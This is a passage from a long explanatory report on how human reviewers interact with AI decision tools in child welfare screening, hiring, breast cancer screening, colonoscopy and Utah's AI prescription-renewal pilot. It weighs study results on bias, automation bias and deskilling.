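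Feedback doesn't seem to explain the results, because Allegheny's screeners rarely learned what happened to a family after their decision. None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which conditions an agency could safely drop.

A study of transcribed discussions among caseworkers suggests that they can also be too quick to explain away a score. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, reports that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention only to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on history and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. This objection is often valid, but caseworkers can raise it in any case, even when the score is right.

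### Where the tools stand now

Allegheny has revised its tool several times. A version introduced in November 2018 stopped predicting new reports and using public benefits data. It also added a low-risk label that recommends against an investigation. Staff can depart from that recommendation without special approval. A third version followed in July 2019.

The county also commissioned an outside evaluation, published in 2019. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool improved the accuracy of decisions to investigate but may have slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions not to. It narrowed the racial gap in screening but may have widened the racial gap in accuracy. The county has nonetheless faced widespread criticism over the tool's possible effects on Black families.

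Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped earlier tools from private companies after short trials because of high error rates and a lack of transparency. Los Angeles later began working with Allegheny's developers on a new one. By 2021, 26 US states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Interest has since spread to other decisions. Indiana has begun a three-year federal pilot to build an algorithm that matches foster children with families, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

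Oregon stopped using its screening algorithm in 2022 over concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California's social services department abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. As in Amsterdam, doing without an algorithm leaves the decisions with staff who may be biased too. Before Allegheny County had an algorithm, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely than those about white children to lead to an investigation.

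## Hiring: whether people correct a biased recommendation

A recruiter who reviews an AI's recommendation often has little to check it against besides the CV that the AI has already processed, whereas Allegheny County's child welfare staff could compare a score with a family's records and the caller's account. In two large experiments, people's choices moved towards the bias of the AI that advised them. In one of them, professionals also kept their own bias when a fairer AI advised them. By contrast, recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal contacted a more even mix of women and men than the portal's algorithm would have, although women were still less likely than men to hear from them.

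### Where AI enters hiring

Employers use AI to write job adverts, search CV databases, rank applications and score video interviews. HR Dive reported that 65% of recruiters in an Employ Inc. survey used AI. The recruiter may see a shortlist, a ranking, or a grade beside each applicant, sometimes with reasons.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated CV screening and found that some AI systems discriminated significantly by gender and race, especially against Black men. Colorado and California have adopted rules for employers that use AI hiring tools. In one survey, 80% of organisations with these tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), but that figure doesn't show how careful the review is.

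### The European experiment: design

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a biased AI. The professionals were to choose between real people with real money at stake, so the researchers first needed a pool of applicants. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did two tasks. For the "job", they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as they could, and they averaged 61. For the "loan", they decided how much they would repay if they borrowed 100 points and turned them into 300. They could keep everything, but on average they chose to repay 108.

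The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an interview score based on questions about motivation and self-confidence. These models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. The researchers had first tried reweighting the training data, as Amsterdam did, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

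That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair AI and a third saw grades from a generic one. For each applicant they hired, human resources professionals earned 4 points per correct sum, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. Bankers earned whatever the borrower had decided to repay. Since 100 points were worth €4.30, a professional who hired someone who got 60 sums right earned about €6.

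Before choosing, the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. The professionals split almost evenly between preferring men and preferring women, while Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

The researchers showed participants the AI's preferences in the same format. They told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than most recruiters get in practice. They told people with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. For each pair, the screen showed a plus, minus or equals sign beside every characteristic and an overall grade.

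### The European experiment: results

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, although the researchers had expected the fair one to have more influence. The professionals also rated the two as about equally fair.

They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest difference in the experiment, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A coin toss would have given 50%. This was costly, because the AI's recommended applicants did better than the ones people chose:

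| | Chosen without AI | Chosen with AI | Recommended by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, generic AI (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI (correct sums) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Lending, generic AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |

The last column may flatter the AI, since the researchers had no separate set of applicants on which to test their models.

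The AI recommendations had only a weak influence, but they still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not shrink. Removing this advantage for women differs from the usual concern about gender bias in hiring, which is discrimination against them. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

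Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals overrode the fair AI in favour of the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. They describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

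The researchers also tested whether accurate and fair advice could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and an employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. With a perfect AI, the employer sees 7 and 6 and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers found no sign of this effect. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

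### What the European design leaves out

The professionals and the AI had the same information about each applicant. The professionals couldn't phone an applicant or read a cover letter. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers said that people were better than AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no chance to do so. The professionals therefore lacked the kind of outside information that probably helped Allegheny's staff.

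The financial incentives were also small. Following the generic AI would have earned a human resources professional about 84 cents more, and nobody had to work with the person they hired or risk a discrimination claim. The "fair" models were not entirely fair either, since they still graded job applicants partly on their age and income. These limits make the exact rate of agreement a poor guide to how often people would follow an AI in real offices. They give less reason to doubt the finding that experienced professionals followed an AI just as often after a warning that it could lead them to discriminate.

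### The University of Washington experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people agreed much more closely with a biased AI. They used an online platform to recruit 528 people in the United States, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was an unqualified decoy. Anyone who avoided the decoy had to choose either more white candidates or more non-white ones.

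Participants did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. They based the moderate level on how often three real language models had preferred white candidates, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. For eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, they estimated these rates:

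| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. When hiring for eight low-paid jobs, they followed severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time.

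Participants had some excuse for following the biased recommendations. Using a recommendation to choose among four equally good candidates seems reasonable, and each person saw only one moderately biased set and one severely biased set, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. But recruiters face close calls too, and a candidate who loses all of them because of race is harmed even if the recruiter acted reasonably.

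Participants were even-handed without AI, but people making real hiring decisions may not be. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The difference may be because attitudes have improved since then, or because people choose more carefully in an experiment.

### What reduced the effect

The University of Washington reported that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. The test estimates how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status from how quickly they sort words and pictures. The paper's evidence for a reduction in bias is weaker than the 13% figure suggests. Participants who took the test first made less stereotyped choices overall, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The analysis also combined rounds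 with and without AI, so the test may have made choices less stereotyped without helping people resist biased advice. Participants' test scores didn't predict their decisions.

Distrust of the AI only sometimes helped people resist its bias. Among participants who later called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by about 4 percentage points on average when it matched common stereotypes, and by 49 points when it went against them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people resist a bias they recognise and may miss one they don't expect. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no clear difference.

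The most dependable remedy in the experiment was an unbiased AI. With neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often.

### Two failures with different remedies

That remedy wasn't enough in Europe, where the professionals still favoured Germans when they had the fair AI. A reviewer can therefore fail by passing on a biased AI's bias or by adding bias to the decisions of a fairer one. A simple model shows why it is hard to avoid both. Suppose a reviewer adopts the AI's choice in a share r of cases and otherwise chooses alone. Let the gap be the number of percentage points by which choices favour men over equally good women. Then:

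final gap = (1 − r) × reviewer's gap + r × AI's gap

When r is 0.9, an AI with a 40-point gap and an unbiased reviewer produce a final gap of 36 points. When r is 0.1, an unbiased AI and a reviewer with a 10-point gap produce a final gap of 9 points. Telling reviewers to rely less on the AI narrows the gap in the first case but widens it in the second.

The model also shows how an AI that people mostly ignore could reverse a bias, as the generic AI did in Europe. If reviewers favour women by 4 points, the AI favours men by 60 and r is 0.1, the final gap is 2.4 points in favour of men. But the model doesn't explain why the fair AI removed the bias towards women so completely when the professionals relied on it so little. Perhaps some of them paid less attention to gender because they were told that the AI treated it as irrelevant.

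The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why participants relied on the AI so much more in the American one. The European professionals stated their own preferences first and saw the AI's reasoning, while the American participants had a time limit and several equally good candidates.

Reviewers would have to follow the AI selectively to reduce both kinds of bias, and they need help to do that. The interviewed professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflict, so guidance from an employer that tolerates discrimination could make discrimination worse. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems more promising than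 a general warning, which the experiment's participants had already received.

### Recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied real recruitment at Jobindex, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 suitable people. Since 2023, the recruiter has first seen an algorithm's list of 100 candidates, and can either use it or go straight to a manual search. The search results show experience, education and skills, but hide names, photos, birth dates and gender.

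The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the corresponding share for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For comparison, they calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the same number of people from the top of the algorithm's list.

| Method | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
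|---|---|
| Algorithm alone (hypothetical) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and also searched | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from the later search | 0.876 |

If the algorithm alone had contacted 100 out of every 10,000 men, it would have contacted about 70 out of every 10,000 women.

The best evidence that the recruiters corrected the algorithm comes from the vacancies where they used its list. For these vacancies, the algorithm's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people the recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791, which is more than a quarter of the way from 0.710 to parity.

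Kaya and Bogers also conclude that combining recruiters and AI is fairer than recruiters alone, but this is less certain because recruiters decided when to use the algorithm's list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it looked. The algorithm's ratio was 0.710 for vacancies where they used the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. Its recommendations were therefore about 0.03 closer to parity where recruiters used the list than where they didn't. That is most of the 0.04 difference between the combined method and recruiters alone, so the choice of vacancies may explain much of the apparent benefit.

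The overall ratios also compare all women with all men in the database, without adjusting for their qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every candidate fairly. But the mix of vacancies can't be the whole explanation, because men had the advantage in about 85% of job categories when the researchers compared only CVs in the same category. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, and 1.39 in women's favour among executives and board members.

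It isn't clear how the recruiters improved the balance. Kaya and Bogers suggest they may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not, but that would be difficult with names and photos hidden. Another possibility is that the algorithm's training data reflects a period when recruiters could still see those details, so today's recruiters could partly undo the old bias just by judging candidates without them. Unlike the participants in the two experiments, the recruiters could also look beyond the algorithm's list and search the whole database.

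Unlike the judges in the bail studies, the recruiters differed little from one another. Differences between them accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio. Jobindex has no data on whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether more women got jobs.

### Targeted review

An employer with thousands of applications can't recheck them all, but it could start with those in which bias is most likely to have changed the result. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring every candidate twice. The second time, the auditor changes protected characteristics such as sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged group and leaves everything else alone. Then:

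shift = original score − score after the change

A large negative shift means these characteristics lowered the candidate's score considerably. Barach counts a candidate as harmed if the system rejected them but would have let them through after the change. One such candidate scored 28.1 and failed, but scored 66.3 after the change.

If reviewers had checked the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts in either direction, they would have found 55% of the harmed candidates. They would have found 6% if they had checked 5% at random or chosen cases by membership of a disadvantaged group. Starting with the largest shifts, they would have needed to check only 1% of decisions to find half of the harmed candidates, but 34% to find 80%.

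Barach tested the method on a standard set of US census records, not on decisions by an employer or a hiring system. A simple model was trained to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and Barach treated a prediction of high income as passing the screening. Of the 14,653 records tested, 0.9%, or about 130, met the definition of harm. Barach also applied the method to criminal risk data.

With the same information, an auditor could also do better than the headline comparison suggests. The study defines harm by the two scores, so anyone who has both can list every harmed candidate without ranking cases by the size of the shift. That list would contain 0.9% of decisions and, by the study's definition, include everyone who was harmed. The 55% figure is therefore a good argument against checking cases at random, but it isn't evidence that the method finds discrimination by any independent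 standard.

The definition misses some bias because education and working hours stay the same in the second score, even though they differ between groups and may reflect earlier discrimination. Even reversing every decision that changed on rescoring would have raised women's pass rate only from 8% of men's to 45%. Under a common American rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a sign of possible discrimination.

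Targeted review also requires access that many employers lack, because the auditor must rescore candidates through the actual system and know its pass mark. The auditor must also decide which characteristics to change. A reviewer then judges each case, and might share the AI's bias or add another. Targeting helps with the first of the two failures by pointing reviewers to decisions the AI may have got wrong. The employer would also have to compare reviewers' final decisions across groups to detect the second.

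Both checks depend on knowing which group each candidate belongs to. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender to prevent recruiters from considering it, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many CVs. That works well for gender in Denmark, but would be much less reliable for race or disability. Barach suggests letting auditors use this information while keeping it out of the scoring system. An employer could also keep it from recruiters.

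## Breast cancer screening: AI introduced through clinical trials

Breast cancer screening programmes can eventually find out whether most of their readings were right, from biopsies and from cancers that appear later. A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women used these results to test an AI system that decided how many radiologists would read each woman's images. Radiologists working with the AI found 29% more cancers while doing 44% less reading, and false alarms hardly increased. However, other research has found that radiologists often go along with an AI when it is wrong, which makes them a weaker safeguard.

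### Double reading

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, since one may notice a tumour that the other overlooks. In Sweden, a radiologist can also send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. Lång (2023), the Swedish trial's first report, cites an estimate that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one for every 2,300 women screened. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so a screening programme that could identify which images need a second reader would save radiologists' time.

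### How the trial divided the work

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled women at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 opted out. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer randomly assigned her to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

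The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10:

| Score | Intended share of examinations | Radiologists | Suspicious areas marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | No |
| 8–9 | About 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | Yes |

Readers could see the AI's score from the start but were instructed to turn on its marks only after reading the images themselves. They were to recall women with roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist always made the decision, whereas the AI in Utah's prescription pilot can act without a doctor's approval. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the images as usual.

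A made-up example shows what this division of work can achieve. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have a detectable cancer, and the AI places 50 of those 60 in its top tenth. Suppose also that one reader finds 70% of cancers and two readers together find 80%.

| Arrangement | Readings | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everyone | 20,000 | 48 |
| Two readers for the top tenth, one for the rest | 11,000 | 47 |
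| The same, with marks that raise detection in the top tenth to 90% | 11,000 | 52 |

Dividing the work by risk cuts the number of readings by 45% but results in one missed cancer, and the marks more than make up for that loss. MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the division of work together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Cancers found and false alarms

The researchers published their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, summarises the 2023 interim report on the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the results suggested that screening had not become worse when radiologists did less reading of scans.

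Hernström and colleagues then reported on all the women:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The increase in detection was now statistically significant, with a plausible range of 9% to 51%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and trusted it more as the trial went on, though the estimate could also have grown by chance.

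The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the AI put in its highest category, despite the instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The AI gave 3,800 women a score of 10, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled in the whole AI group. Recalling every woman with a 10 would have produced far more false alarms. This is good evidence that the radiologists' review was useful, even though the trial didn't include a group in which the AI decided alone.

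### Cancers that appear between screenings

A woman whose cancer is missed has the same screening record as a healthy woman until she develops symptoms. The early results therefore couldn't show how many cancers the new arrangement missed. Missed cancers were a particular concern among women with low scores, whose images were now read by one reader instead of two. That reader also knew the AI had scored them as low-risk. A researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) points out that readers miss more cancers when cancer is rarer among the images they read.

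The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers also tend to be more aggressive. Counting them took two years of follow-up, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues did not publish the results until 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

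There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI arrangement would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The estimated rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is too strong, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

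Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did improve significantly:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

But sensitivity also rises if screening finds tumours that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). The two groups should have started with about the same number of tumours, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, counting those found at screening and between screenings. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that ordinary screening would have found a round later, when they were harder to treat, but others may never have needed treatment. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening would suggest that the AI led to earlier diagnoses.

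The types of cancer found give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Among ductal cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue, radiologists in each group found three of the lowest grade, while high-grade cases rose from 20 to 32 with AI. This is evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

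### Age, density, ethnicity and equipment

Radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it in every ten-year age group, but they also raised more false alarms among women aged 60 and over. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, and *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. The researchers sized the trial to measure the overall rate of interval cancers, so estimates for smaller groups are less certain.

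Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, but an improvement on average could hide a real loss for women with this type of cancer.

The trial has no results by ethnicity because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, don't routinely record it. Up to 35% of the women the programme serves have an immigrant background. As with Jobindex and gender, a clinic that doesn't record ethnicity can't check whether the AI works equally well for all ethnic groups.

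An audit of another medical algorithm uncovered a large racial disparity. A commercial model in the United States selected patients for extra care using their past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other equally ill patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. According to Sánchez, when researchers simulated a version based on illness itself, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Researchers can check a mammography model against biopsies, which are a much better measure than spending, but the model could still perform worse for women who were poorly represented in its training data.

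All the mammograms in MASAI came from one manufacturer's machines, and the trial tested one version of one AI system. The Toronto kidney model failed after a change of file format, so a programme with different machines has reason to run its own silent trial first. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently, and it turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. It is tempting to skip local testing because the software is easy to install. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that getting started is in principle "merely to integrate an AI software into existing IT systems".

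### What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

MASAI measured the average result of people and AI working together. Other researchers have specifically studied cases in which the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were shown ratings from what they believed was an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

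| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's rating was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in practice, since 30% of the AI's later ratings were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers. The figures also compare only right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without AI.

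A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), did include unaided reading. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, first without AI and then with a real commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less actively when they had the AI. In the earlier formula for review, c, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects, was only a little over half of what the readers achieved unaided.

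The same readers did better with AI when it raised false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without AI. The AI marked anything with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so readers may have found a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which the AI's highest score was 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked that mammogram without AI, and only two did with it.

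The researchers conclude that developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms. But they warn against simply adding more marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice from a language model still made their diagnoses worse. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

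These results are compatible with MASAI's because the AI's misses are a small share of the cases in a screening programme. In the made-up example, suppose the low scores made readers complacent, so that they found only 50% of the cancers outside the top tenth instead of 70%. They would miss two more cancers, but the programme would still find 50, compared with 48 under double reading. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* likewise found that readers distinguished cancers from healthy cases better overall with an AI. The combined result can therefore improve despite strong automation bias, as long as the AI rarely misses a cancer.

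A programme could also hide the AI's result until the radiologists have finished reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if neither had seen anything suspicious. This preserves the radiologists' independent judgment but doesn't reduce the number of initial readings. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which AI was added to a single radiologist's reading and detection rose by only 4–5% compared with double reading. They think MASAI's larger gain may be partly due to radiologists seeing the AI's scores and marks, although the software also differed.

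### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Doctors who use AI every day might also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of quality, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Across 44 randomized trials, AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7% (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

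*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

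The main objection is that the patients examined before and after the AI was introduced may have differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't explain how patients came to be in the group without AI. It also lacks data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which affects how much they find.

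Some of the study's own figures also raise doubts. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. When doctors did use the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

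Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the result because experienced doctors' skills wouldn't change much in a few months. But this is also a reason to doubt that AI eroded those skills so quickly. A fall in attention seems more plausible, since it could happen within weeks. The researchers later called their work hypothesis-generating. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence as inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

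### Why skill loss would weaken human review

A radiologist has to find a cancer without the AI's help to catch one that the AI has missed. If that ability declines, review protects patients less, even if a radiologist still signs every decision. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right when the AI was wrong.

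Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. Radiologists who train in an AI-supported programme may read fewer images, and will usually see an AI score beside each one. The trial can't show how well they would catch the AI's errors, a problem that also arose with newer child welfare staff in Allegheny County. A programme might not notice a decline in radiologists' skill, since its overall results would stay good as long as the AI worked well. The decline would become obvious if the software failed or new equipment made the software less accurate, which is when the programme would most need its radiologists.

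In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable because a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths can spend more on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each finding. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI turned off. This seems sensible even if the Polish result is wrong, because the separate measurements would show whether there is a problem.

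### Adoption in 2026

Screening programmes have differed in the evidence they waited for before adopting AI. Many Swedish regions were already using it when the final MASAI results came out, and Lund University expected more to start. Several programmes in Sweden and Denmark adopted it largely because they were short of staff, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, while Norway, Australia and the United Kingdom were running their own randomized trials.

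The Swedish regions now have good evidence for the arrangement that MASAI tested, at least with similar equipment and experienced radiologists. But a region that gives up routine double reading can no longer compare the two arrangements as the trial did, and may not have enough radiologists to bring double reading back. It could still have two radiologists read a small random sample of low-scoring mammograms without seeing the AI's score. That would give an early estimate of how many cancers the new arrangement misses, and the radiologists would keep some practice in reading without AI.

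## Prescription renewals in Utah: authority handed over in phases

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving each one and later without. The main evidence so far is how often the company's own doctors agreed with its system, which they did most of the time in the first five months. In the Swedish mammography trial, by contrast, researchers could check readers' decisions against biopsies and later cancers. Utah's first phase is also too small to show whether the system is safe for every group of patients. The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had started, and asked for it to be suspended.

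### What the state agreed to

People with long-term conditions often take the same drug for years and need a clinician to renew the prescription. Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot and a telehealth service, proposed to automate these renewals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The agency that regulates the field, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign.

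The parties signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The programme went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The Division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic's AI for authorising renewals, or the rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to give patients their medical records.

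That last promise fits poorly with the state's public account. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a doctor is accountable for every order and that doctors' licensing standards have not changed. Yet the regulator has agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only involvement is having their name on the prescription, though a patient can still sue.

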